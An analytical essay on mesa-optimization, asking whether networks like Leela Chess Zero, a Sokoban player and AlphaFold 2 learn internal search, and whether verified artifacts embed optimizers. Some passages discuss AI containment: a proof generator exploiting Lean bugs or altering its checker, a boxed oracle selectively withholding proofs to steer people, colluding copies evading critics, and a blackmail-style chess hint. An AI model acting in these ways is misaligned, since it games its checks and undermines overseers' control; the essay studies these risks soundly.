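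- *Search over alternatives* compares candidates. The program squares 1.40, 1.41 and 1.42, and keeps 1.41 because its square is closest to 2.
- An *outward goal* is a preference about something beyond the answer. The program would have one if it picked its answers so that people would use it more often.

A program that searches over alternatives for the best score is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Refinement is less clear. Gradient descent changes one candidate at a time, but it counts as an optimizer because each change is meant to improve an explicit score, which the averaging rule lacks. Neither refinement nor search implies a goal about the outside world, since a chess program can compare millions of positions without having any goal beyond the board.

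### When would training produce a search?

Hubinger and colleagues list conditions that make mesa-optimization more or less likely. Their main argument concerns whether the optimization happens during training, which can prepare good rules of thumb in advance, or at run time, when the network works out an answer for each case as it arises. A search at run time can concentrate on one case, whereas rules prepared in advance have to cover every kind of case.

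They illustrate this with a toy model. A task has *N* kinds of case, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training applies *P* bits of optimization, where each bit halves the range of possible policies. It costs *f*(*x*) bits to produce a network that can apply *x* bits of its own to each case, and training spreads the remaining bits evenly over all the cases. Each case then receives

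(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 50*x*. With 10 kinds of case, a network that doesn't search gets 100 bits per case, while one that searches, applying 10 bits of its own, gets 50 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 kinds of case, the first network gets 1 bit and the second gets 10.5. With these numbers, the network that searches gets more bits per case once there are more than 50 kinds of case. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model contains many questionable simplifications.

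The other conditions are less formal. Pressure to keep the network simple favours search, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. When the network must answer quickly, prepared rules have the advantage. If the designers supply a search themselves, the network has less reason to learn one. Training a network to predict people may encourage search, because people often optimize and a network that can reason about optimization may reuse that ability.

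These conditions predate AlphaFold 2 and today's theorem provers, so the table is an inference from the conditions rather than a finding. The table's proof generator is a language model that writes a whole proof without reasoning first or using Lean.

| Condition | Structure predictor such as AlphaFold 2 | One-pass proof generator |
|---|---|---|
| Varied cases favour search | Moderate pull: proteins vary greatly, but related ones share shapes and the alignment supplies clues | Strong pull: theorems that look alike can need quite different arguments |
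| Pressure for a compact policy favours search | Fairly strong pull: the same physics folds every protein, so a scoring rule plus a search would be compact | Strong pull: a small set of rules can generate a vast range of proofs |
| Limited computation discourages search | Room for some: 48 blocks, which the system runs several times | Little room before each word, though the network can reread what it has written |
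| A search supplied by the designers reduces the need | Partly applies: programs search for related proteins, but not for shapes | Does not apply: the designers supply none |
| Predicting people favours search | Hardly applies | Applies, because language models learn from human text |

The case for a learned search looks stronger for the proof generator. But some of the conditions favor search while others work against it, and nobody knows how much each one matters, so researchers have to look inside actual networks to find out.

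### Look-ahead in chess and planning in Sokoban

Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a programmed search would plausibly have to learn something like search. Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine that normally combines a network with a programmed tree search, offers a way to test this. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It evaluates each position once and picks a move, yet it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

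They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly, such as by removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied its internal activity for a single square from the altered position into the run on the original. If this made the network much less likely to choose the correct move, it must have been using information stored at that square.

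One important square was where the player would move next, after the opponent's reply. Changing the activity there reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55. A simple classifier could also identify the square of the player's next move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

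This is strong evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) came closer to testing this, using 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network considers alternatives, though far fewer than a programmed tree search does. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, but the seventh was hard to read.

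A programmed search may not remove the need for a learned one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's network learns to predict how often the tree search will visit each move. Looking ahead presumably helps it do that, so the programmed search may have encouraged the network to learn its own. The same could happen to a proof generator that learns from the records of a tree search.

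Sandmann and colleagues' main finding is that a network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output did not. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but later layers favoured safer moves. When they counteracted this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Finding a search inside a network therefore doesn't establish that the search decides the output.

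Another example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo a bad push. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that carries information forward from one step to the next. It has an internal plan that predicts and influences the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute, a behavior that training rewarded. These findings fit another of Hubinger and colleagues' conditions, that memory makes it easier to learn an optimization process.

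The learned planner has limits that a textbook planning algorithm would not. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that on one level of 40 by 40 squares, the plan faded and the network could not extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares.

Chess and Sokoban favour planning because the best move now depends on later moves. These results show that training can produce internal planning, but they don't show that a protein-folding network plans, because it makes no moves. A proof generator is more like a game player, because an early step is useful only if later steps can complete the argument. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also cites evidence that language models represent words they have yet to write, for example in poetry. This is look-ahead, but it doesn't show that a model compares several possible proofs.

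### The energy function inside AlphaFold 2

Proteins tend to fold into shapes with low energy. A program could therefore predict a structure by searching for the lowest-energy shape, if it had an accurate energy formula and could search an astronomical number of shapes. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold 2 learned something like this formula and uses evolutionary data to avoid most of the search. In their account, the alignment of related proteins gives the network a shape close to the right one, and later layers then adjust it toward the nearest energy minimum, by this learned measure. They call this an "unrolled optimizer" because successive layers perform successive optimization steps. If they are right, AlphaFold 2 is a narrow kind of mesa-optimizer that refines one structure using a learned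 score.

To test the scoring part, they removed the alignment and gave AlphaFold 2 candidate structures, or *decoys*, in the input it normally uses for templates. They blanked out each decoy's sequence and most of its side-chain atoms, which could have given away the answer. They then scored each decoy by combining the network's confidence with how closely its output matched the decoy.

The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The average rank correlation between this score and the decoys' true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures, and 0.760 for Rosetta's energy formula. But when AlphaFold 2 had neither an alignment nor a template, its predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408. The TM-score measures overall similarity, with a maximum of 1, and a score above 0.5 generally means two structures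 have the same fold. AlphaFold 2 could therefore identify good structures that it could not produce by itself.

Roney and Ovchinnikov then added a search outside the network. One copy of AlphaFold 2 generated a structure from an adjustable sequence, a second copy scored that structure for the real protein, and a program kept adjusting the sequence to raise the score. Compared with ordinary AlphaFold 2 without an alignment, this raised the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins. They suggest that the added search ranged more widely than the network's own optimization. The improvement is some evidence against a thorough internal search, because such a search would have left less to gain.

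The scoring result is strong, but a network can score structures well without using the score to build them. The claim that AlphaFold 2's later layers descend an energy function is still a hypothesis. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* adds some support for a learned energy function, since it found that AlphaFold's scores for proteins that attach to the protein LC8 correlate with how tightly they bind in experiments. However, it concludes that the learned function probably resembles the natural one only near its low points. Such a function could guide small corrections to a nearly correct structure, but might be a poor guide for a search that starts far away.

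### Inside the folding networks

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, followed the computation from layer to layer by transplanting internal activity between proteins in three networks: ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2. For example, they took activity from a protein with a hairpin, where the chain doubles back on itself, inserted it into a protein with helices at the same position, and checked whether the predicted structure gained a hairpin.

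They first found about 4,000 cases in which transplanting everything worked, then transplanted one block at a time. Transplanting sequence information worked best in the first block, where it succeeded in about 40% of these cases, and its effect fell sharply after the first eight blocks. Transplanting the pair representation became effective only around block 25. Early layers apparently pass on chemical properties such as electric charge, and later layers turn them into distances. Changing the charge or distance information directly also produced hairpins, so the networks use it.

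Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, measured how well they could read the final distances from OpenFold's pair representation after each of its 48 layers. Across 552 proteins, their main measure of fit, which is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.50 to 0.83 by about layer 18, hardly changed until layer 33, and reached 0.93 at the end. They also looked for impossible triangles, in which one side is longer than the other two combined. These violations decreased in two episodes and increased in between.

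We might expect a network that moved downhill at every layer to improve more steadily. But the measurements capture only what the researchers could decode, so they do not rule out an unrolled optimizer. Khire and colleagues also got similar trends after shuffling the errors, so it is unclear whether the network was specifically correcting the triangles.

In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) split ESMFold's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern, and had a language model label 8,567 of them. In the pair representation, 91% of the features described geometry, such as contact between two amino acids. Features of the single representation, which describes individual amino acids, predicted how accurate each part of the structure would be. This fits the idea that the network tracks the quality of the structure it predicts, but a correlation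 can't show that it uses this information to choose between structures.

To compare alternative folds, AlphaFold 2 would need to represent more than one. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, looked for hidden alternatives by weakening and slightly smoothing the network's parameters. As these changes became stronger, the predicted structure of the protein ubiquitin unfolded in roughly the order known from experiments, whereas random changes of the same size produced broken chains. The parameters therefore seem to contain information about more than the final structure. But the method never produced the other fold of KaiB, a protein that switches between two folds, in any of the five versions of AlphaFold 2 that Mehta tested.

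Chang and Perez (2024), in *AlphaFold2 knows some protein folding principles*, argue that the network learned something about how proteins fold, as well as their final shapes. According to Mehta, they ran it without alignments or templates, and the intermediate structures were consistent with experiments. Khire and colleagues cite earlier work in which structure predictors did not seem to simulate folding. Even if Chang and Perez are right, a series of structures leading to one fold is refinement and doesn't show that the network compared several folds.

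The lack of evidence for such a comparison is only weak evidence that none takes place. Lu and colleagues and Khire and colleagues all switched off recycling, which removed the extra passes in which a longer search could happen. Khire and colleagues also kept only proteins that OpenFold predicts fairly well, while Lu and colleagues studied only short stretches of the chain. In chess, Jenner and colleagues chose hard positions and knew the best line of play, so they knew which squares to examine. For a folding network, nobody knows what a rejected fold would look like in the internal activity.

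### Could a search over structures lead to an outward goal?

Suppose further research shows that AlphaFold 2 does search over many structures for the one with the lowest learned score. We can write this score as *E*(*s*, *x*), where *s* is the protein's sequence and *x* is a set of atomic coordinates. If the user deletes the file or the laboratory buys more computers, neither *s* nor *x* changes, so the score stays the same. The score therefore can't favour one state of the outside world over another, however thorough the search is.

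The way Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 gives no obvious reason for it to develop an outward goal. They compared the network's output with structures it had no way to change, some determined in laboratories and some predicted by an earlier version of the network.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that training selects networks by their outputs, so the score a network learns to use internally can differ from the objective its designers used. If nearly all the training proteins were compact, for example, a network might learn to score compact shapes too highly and fold a loose protein too tightly. The prediction would be wrong, but the error would not be an attempt to influence anyone.

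Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives and search methods extend to the real world. For a structure predictor to become one, its score would have to depend on events outside the file, its outputs would have to be able to affect those events, and it would need some model of those effects.

Feedback from users could be a first step toward giving a network a goal. Suppose laboratories use a system's predictions to interpret ambiguous measurements, and its developers keep whichever version agrees best with the structures the laboratories publish. The developers would then be selecting partly for predictions that sway the laboratories. That selection alone wouldn't give the network a goal, but the network's success would now depend on how people respond to its output.

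A proof generator is closer to having a goal about the outside world because it usually starts as a language model, which has learned a great deal about people and computers. Its internal objective may also be ambiguous. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to press a button that always turns on a lamp. During training, an agent that values light and one that values pressing the button behave identically. Similarly, a network that searches for valid proofs and one that searches for files that Lean accepts will produce the same kind of output until one of them finds a bug in Lean's kernel.

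If the network can only write a proof, the worst it can do to get Lean to accept it is to submit a file that exploits a bug in Lean. If the network can also run commands on the computer where Lean is installed, it could get a file accepted by altering the checker. The same objective would then give the network a reason to change something outside the proof.

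## When does a checked artifact itself contain an optimizer?

A static artifact can pass a formal check and still contain an optimizer. The source code of a chess program, for example, is fixed text. Someone could prove in Lean that the program never makes an illegal move, and it would still search for a good move every time it ran.

### An algorithm as the artifact

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each produced an artifact of this kind, an algorithm for the problem 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem consists of a row of on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a required position for up to three switches, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in that position. For example, one rule might require switch 4 to be off, switch 7 to be on or switch 9 to be on. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With *n* switches there are 2^*n*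 settings to try, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. The *exponential time hypothesis* of 1999 was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero.

Both algorithms refute the hypothesis. According to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. That exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the other algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Each artifact consists of a procedure and a proof that it gives the right answer within the stated time, and both companies formalised their results in Lean.

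The algorithms count the good settings, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings are good, meaning they satisfy both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, we can't count the good settings for each rule separately and multiply, which would take far less work in a large puzzle.

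The method avoids this by changing the second rule. It writes "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, and replaces switch 2 in that rule with a blend: (1 − *T*) times switch 2, plus *T* times switch 3. The count then depends on *T* and here equals 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so at *T* = 0, where the rules are the original ones, the count is 5. Larger puzzles produce more complicated curves, and most of the difficulty is in finding values of *T* at which an interconnected puzzle splits with little computation.

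Anyone who can count good settings can also find one by fixing the switches one at a time and counting again after each. With switch 1 off, two good settings remain, so it stays off. Turning switch 2 off as well leaves none, so switch 2 must be on. With switch 3 off, one good setting remains, so off, on, off is a solution.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, points out that Anthropic's method can also count the settings that satisfy exactly *j* rules, for every *j*. In the example, one setting satisfies neither rule, two satisfy one rule and five satisfy both. If no setting satisfies every rule, the largest *j* with a nonzero count is the best score any setting can reach. Used this way, the method optimizes an explicit objective, though it handles the settings collectively instead of comparing them one by one.

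Even that qualification does not apply to OpenAI's algorithm on any puzzle people could write down. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the main version tries every setting for puzzles with fewer than 2^(10^10) switches, and that the faster version does the same until the switches and rules total 2^131071. He also confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.

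Nobody will run either algorithm in practice, and Majdoddin says both papers acknowledge this. For puzzles with as many rules as switches, he lowered the size at which Anthropic's method provably overtakes the best known algorithms from about 2^33858 rules to 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search method that practical solvers use.

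The same artifact therefore has two uses. A theorist who wants to know whether the exponential time hypothesis is true needs only the proof, which Lean can check without solving any puzzles. An engineer who wanted to solve a puzzle would have to run the procedure. An optimizer counts as embedded if using the solution means running the optimizer, so whether this artifact has an embedded optimizer depends on what the user wants it for.

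### Proofs that double as programs

The procedure and the proof about it are separate in the 3-SAT algorithms, but they can also be the same thing. Lean treats a proof that something exists as a pair consisting of the thing itself and a proof that it has the right property. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) shows this with the statement that 3 is odd, meaning that 3 = 2*k* + 1 for some *k*. The proof supplies *k* = 1, and the kernel would reject *k* = 2.

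Now take the claim that every non-empty finite list of numbers has a largest element. We can prove it like this:

1. If the list has one element, that element is the largest.
2. If it has more, set the first element aside. The remaining list is shorter, so by the same argument it has a largest element, *m*.
3. Compare the first element with *m*. Whichever is larger is the largest in the whole list.

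This proof is also a program. Given the list 3, 8, 5, it finds that 5 is the largest element of the list containing only 5, then that 8 is the larger of 8 and 5, and then that 8 is the largest of all three. If the numbers are scores for different bottle designs, the program finds the best score, so the proof is itself a tiny optimizer.

The kernel checks the proof by confirming that its steps are valid for an arbitrary list, so it doesn't need to find the largest element of any particular list. The optimizer runs only when someone supplies a list and evaluates the program. Some proofs do require the kernel to calculate. For a proof by `decide`, such as the earlier one that 2 + 2 is not 5, the kernel evaluates a small test and confirms that the result is "true". But this calculation only determines whether the kernel accepts the proof.

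Many proofs can't serve as programs. For example, it is easy to prove by contradiction that every infinite sequence of non-negative whole numbers has a smallest term. But no program can always find that term by reading the sequence, because a smaller one might come later. Lean allows such proofs. It also discards the proofs of ordinary theorems when it compiles code, so a programmer who wants to run the list program has to write it as a definition that returns the number along with the proof.

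People do run other checked programs. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file recovers the original, for every compression level and every file smaller than a gigabyte. Compressors of this kind normally search the earlier data for the longest match to what comes next, and the compression level controls how thoroughly they search. So a program can be proved correct and still run a small search each time someone uses it.

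The theorem also doesn't specify which compressed file the program must produce, and a formal check rules out only behavior that violates the theorem. Many different compressed files decompress to the same original, so the proof would still hold for a program that picked a wastefully large one or one that encoded a hidden message.

### Artifacts that respond to events

Some artifacts have to react to their surroundings. In *reactive synthesis*, an engineer specifies in a formal language what a controller must do, and a program constructs a controller that meets the specification whatever inputs it receives.

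Suppose two computers, A and B, share a printer. Each second, either or both may request to print, and a controller must follow three rules. It must never let both print at once. It may let a computer print only if that computer has requested it that second. If a computer makes requests two seconds in a row, the controller must let it print in at least one of those seconds.

The synthesis program treats this as a game against an opponent who decides which computers ask. It first looks for positions that the controller could lose. If both computers asked a second ago and neither got the printer, the opponent can make both ask again, and the controller must break a rule. The program marks this position as lost, then marks any position from which the opponent can force the controller into a lost one, and repeats until it finds no more. A controller that always moves to an unmarked position can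 never fail. One solution gives priority to one computer at a time:

| Priority | Neither asks | Only A asks | Only B asks | Both ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody prints; priority stays with A | A prints; priority passes to B | B prints; priority stays with A | A prints; priority passes to B |
| B | Nobody prints; priority stays with B | A prints; priority stays with B | B prints; priority passes to A | B prints; priority passes to A |

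After 20 seconds there are 4^20, or about a trillion, possible histories of requests, and these eight entries handle all of them. Another program can check every entry against the three rules. The problem is a closed world and the solution passes a complete formal check, but the solution is a policy rather than a single answer. No fixed schedule would work, because the controller's action has to depend on who is making a request.

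The table contains no optimizer. The synthesis program found the table by search, but the finished controller only looks up a response, much as Demski's thermostat turns on the heating without comparing alternatives. Soares's argument for putting a reasoner inside the plan doesn't apply, because the right response depends on only one remembered fact.

Other specifications need far larger controllers. In the worst case, the number of situations that a controller must distinguish grows like 2^(2^*n*) with the length *n* of the specification, and 2^(2^6) is more than 10^19. Chess has the same difficulty, since its rules are fully specified but a table of the best move in every position would be impossibly large. Engineers can instead deliver a program that searches for each response when it is needed. The artifact then contains a search, though they may still be able to prove that it always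 obeys the specification.

The proof also covers only the events that the specification lists. If someone connects a third computer, the table has no entry for it.

Physical artifacts can react too. A designer might make a protein that changes shape and glows when a particular molecule attaches to it. The design is a fixed sequence of amino acids, and the protein responds through chemistry, without comparing options.

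The weights of a trained network are a harder case. They are as static as a list of atomic coordinates, but running them may mean running a learned search, as in the Sokoban player, and putting a language model's weights in a loop can create an agent. People can't read through billions of weights the way they can read every entry in the printer table, and they can't tell from good test scores how the network achieves them.

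### The provability oracle

AI safety researchers have considered whether restricting an AI's output tightly enough could make its artifacts safe even if the AI were hostile. One proposal, the *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, is named after the standard axioms of set theory. It comes at the end of an imaginary dialogue between Alice and Bob.

Alice suggests building an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that it would be only as safe as its goals, and less useful than an AI that can act. An answer containing the code for an acting AI would be just as useful as that AI, but no easier to make safe. Alice proposes locking the system in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers, inside three layers of simulation and with no information about humans. Bob replies that it might deduce a lot from its own code. Alice then limits the answer to a few bits and fixes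 when it arrives. She suggests asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI, but Bob points out that a hostile system could recommend the worse one.

Alice's last version of the AI only tries to prove theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier checks each proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise, and the proof is then destroyed. Bob agrees that this might work, because if the verifier is sound, a 1 means the theorem is provable, whatever the AI's goals are. But he says the system is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He works at MIRI and says that researchers there rarely know which theorem they want to prove, because most of the work is in thinking up the theorems. He says that having this system all along would have put his field perhaps a month ahead.

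Alice then wonders whether the AI could suggest theorems or show people the outline of a design. This worries Bob again because an AI that chooses what to show people has many ways to influence what they build next. The final proof might be valid even if the design it concerns contains something dangerous.

A later proposal is meant to get designs out of the box without giving the AI this choice. It starts with *NP problems*, such as 3-SAT, whose solutions anyone can check quickly. People could ask for the solution that comes first in alphabetical order, so that only one answer is correct. If "off" is written as 0 and "on" as 1, the good settings in the three-switch puzzle are 010, 011, 101, 110 and 111, so the AI would have to return 010 or nothing.

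The verifier then has to confirm that no solution comes earlier, which is harder than checking the one it receives. The proposal uses *interactive proofs*, in which the verifier asks random follow-up questions that a false claim would almost certainly fail. In principle, this works for any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But it's unclear how much extra work the AI would have to do.

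Even this AI has one choice left, which is whether to pretend to fail. If people ask it to prove 100 provable theorems, it can choose which ones to prove, which gives it 2^100 possible patterns of answers. It could use the pattern to steer people towards certain questions. The proposal suggests fixing the list of questions in advance and always waiting the same time for an answer, but describes withheld answers as a possibly fatal problem.

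An artifact can contain an optimizer even when the AI has no choice about what to output. Suppose people ask for the shortest program that beats a certain chess engine within a time limit, with ties broken alphabetically. Only one program fits that request, and it could well contain a search. The proposal includes this risk in its discussion of using the oracle to design better AI. The AI could not have planted anything in such a design, but the design might still be dangerous for the usual reasons that an algorithm found by optimization can be.

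Two other designs could answer ordinary questions about the world, not just formal ones. A *counterfactual oracle* chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. Its designers can arrange this by sometimes hiding the answer and rewarding accuracy only in those cases, so influencing readers can't increase its reward. A *low-bandwidth oracle* can give only a little information, for example by picking from a short list. But the counterfactual design relies on training to give the system the intended goal, whereas the provability oracle is meant to be safe whatever goal the AI has.

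### Separate roles instead of a sealed box

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, would let AI systems produce detailed plans and designs. In his "open agency" model, generative models propose many plans, independent critics help people choose between them, and most are discarded. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with limited time and money, while separate systems monitor the results.

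The separation is between roles, and Drexler stresses that very capable models could fill any of them, so dividing the labour needn't limit competence. He accepts that a single agent is fine for narrow tasks such as playing board games. He is concerned about projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, where, without the separation, one opaque system would set the strategy, do the work and check its own work.

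On this view, an artifact may contain an optimizer if the optimizer has a bounded job and other systems can catch its mistakes. This protection is weaker than a proof because it depends on the critics noticing what is wrong. If one model fills every role, its copies may share blind spots or cooperate with each other. Yudkowsky's nanomachine design would be hard for any group of critics to check.

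The theorem prover Maestro already divides its work in a similar way, but its developers did this to prove more theorems, and one coordinator still directs everything. Maestro therefore shows that separate roles can improve performance, but it doesn't show that they keep a hostile system contained.

### What one bit would have been worth

AI systems have now proved, or helped people prove, many of the theorems that Alice might have chosen. Alpöge and Claude proved her own example, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. We can therefore check how much of the value of such proofs a single bit would have preserved.

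Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the exponential time hypothesis. If a trusted verifier had returned a single 1 for a disproof of that hypothesis, researchers would have known that those proofs no longer supported their conclusions. As Fortnow points out, the conclusions may still be true.

Much of the rest came from reading the proofs. Within days, other researchers had written simpler refutations of the hypothesis and applied the result to other models of computation. Majdoddin's improvements also depended on having Anthropic's full argument. With only a one-bit oracle, the bound on the zeros of the zeta function would have been lost entirely. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the request was for the Riemann hypothesis itself, so the oracle would have returned 0 in August, about three months before Alpöge released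 his proof.

Bob is also right in some cases that choosing the theorem is the hard part. OpenAI's October papers include a way to multiply *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). To get that result as a single yes-or-no answer, someone would first have had to guess the number 2.25, and they still wouldn't know the method.

But he was generalising from his own field. Engineers who verify software usually know what they want to prove, because the program already exists. De Moura mentions that Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt as its engineers wrote it. For such a project, a box that output only "this code is correct" would be very useful, even without showing a proof. People would still have to write the right specification, which de Moura considers a human job.

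But Bob wanted more than a useful result. He wanted an achievement that would protect the world from dangerous AI, and no AI proof has come close to that. OpenAI's October papers covered 372 open problems, and Fortnow wrote that, if they held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. That is far more than the month of progress Bob expected for his own field, but it is still progress in mathematics rather than protection from dangerous AI.

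A more powerful oracle might do little to change this. Fortnow now asks what a fast method for all NP problems would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. The remaining obstacle, according to the NP-oracle proposal itself, is that nobody has a mathematical definition of what would count as an answer to many of the most important questions.

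## Which features of a problem keep optimizers out?

Proofs, protein structures, chip layouts and crystals share four features that are usually credited with keeping optimizers out, but only two of them can do so. One-shot delivery removes the need for an optimizer in the artifact but doesn't affect the system that produces it. A large enough stock of solved examples allows direct prediction, which can make search in that system unnecessary. The other two features, a closed world and solutions that are easy to check, don't keep optimizers out of either the artifact or the system that produces it, and they tend to encourage the use of optimizers in that system.

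The table compares the four domains with chess, a long software task and drug development through clinical trials. Several entries are matters of degree.

| Problem | Closed world? | One-shot? | Decisive check | Solved examples | Optimizer in the artifact? | Leading producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Partly; nature sets the right answer | Yes | Months in a laboratory | Many | No | Direct predictors, often with selection among samples |
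| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Many, but few that resemble open problems | No | Teams of agents |
| Chip layout | Yes, for the proxy score | Yes | Hours to days, then manufacture | Few | No | Programmed searches, which agents have begun to operate |
| Material | Partly | Yes, for the crystal structure | Days to months in a laboratory | Many calculated, fewer made | No | Generators with filters; some agents for synthesis |
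| Playing chess | Yes | No | The result of the game | Many | Usually | Programmers and self-play training |
| Long software task | Rarely | The code is, but its upkeep isn't | Minutes for tests; hidden faults can take years to appear | Many | Depends on the program | Coding agents and people |
| Drug through trials | No | The molecule is, but the trial programme isn't | Years | Few | Not in the molecule | People using AI tools |

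### One-shot delivery

Chess and formal proof are easy to compare because both are closed worlds in which a program can tell at once whether a player has won or a proof is valid. But a chess program also has to respond to its opponent's moves. Soares points out in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that a program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate, as though it had that goal. A proof has nothing to steer, because no opponent responds to it once it is delivered.

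A system that must respond to inputs doesn't always need an optimizer. A small table was enough for the printer controller produced by reactive synthesis, but it wouldn't be enough for chess.

One-shot delivery doesn't limit how the producer works. A drug, for example, is a fixed molecule, but its developers have to use the results of each trial to choose the next dose, patient group or compound.

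### Closed worlds

A closed world mostly makes search easier. A program that has the rules can compute the result of a move without making it, so it can compare many options with little computation. DaemonicSigil observed in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* that chess was then the only task on Ngo's list that people knew how to program, and that chess programs work by searching through moves and evaluating the results. Chip-placement programs also search, because they can evaluate a layout without building it.

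However, a system can do without observation in a closed world, where its own moves determine everything that happens. AlphaChip's policy is an example, since its moves determine everything on the canvas. Running Lean still helps language models prove theorems, even though the contents of a proof file completely determine Lean's response. Predicting that response can take as much work as checking the proof, and the models often get it wrong.

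The answers have to be restricted as well as the problem. In the same discussion, Martin Randall imagined an oracle that could advise a chess player in ordinary language. Its best advice might be to ask the opposing grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, which would hint at knowledge of an affair and frighten him into losing. The rules of chess are unchanged, but an oracle that could only return a legal move couldn't give that advice.

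### Cheap checks

Protein folding and theorem proving both end in a single deliverable, but checking a protein structure costs far more than checking a proof. Suppose a system generates an answer for *g* dollars, checks it for *c* dollars, and succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt. Guessing until an answer passes then costs (*g* + *c*)/*p* on average. If *g* is $1 and *p* is one in a thousand, the total is about $1,000 when checks are free and about $70 million when each check costs $70,000. This kind of optimizer is therefore practical when checks are cheap but not when they are expensive.

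Mathematics and protein folding also differ in their solved examples, so the comparison doesn't prove that ease of checking alone explains why agents lead in mathematics and direct predictors lead in folding. Software suggests that a quick, informative check matters even when it is incomplete. A test suite runs a program on only some inputs, but coding agents still work much as h1 does, using test failures where h1 uses Lean's errors.

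### How automatic checks train agents

Developers also use quick checks earlier, to train the model inside the producer before it receives a problem. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that how easily an AI can be trained to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It helps if people agree on what a good solution is, if a computer can check many solutions within seconds, and if the score closely tracks quality and can rank solutions. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, but Wei notes that averaging such pass-or-fail results over many attempts produces a graded score.

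The usual method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. *ProCredit* (2026) describes the common version, in which a model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training compares the scores. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the choices in the two successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight fail, the scores are identical, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

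This method works on any series of choices. If each attempt is a single piece of text, the model gets better at writing proofs. If an attempt includes running programs and reading error messages, the model also gets better at deciding when to do each. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as a change from models that generate single answers to models that plan, use tools and keep a memory over many steps.

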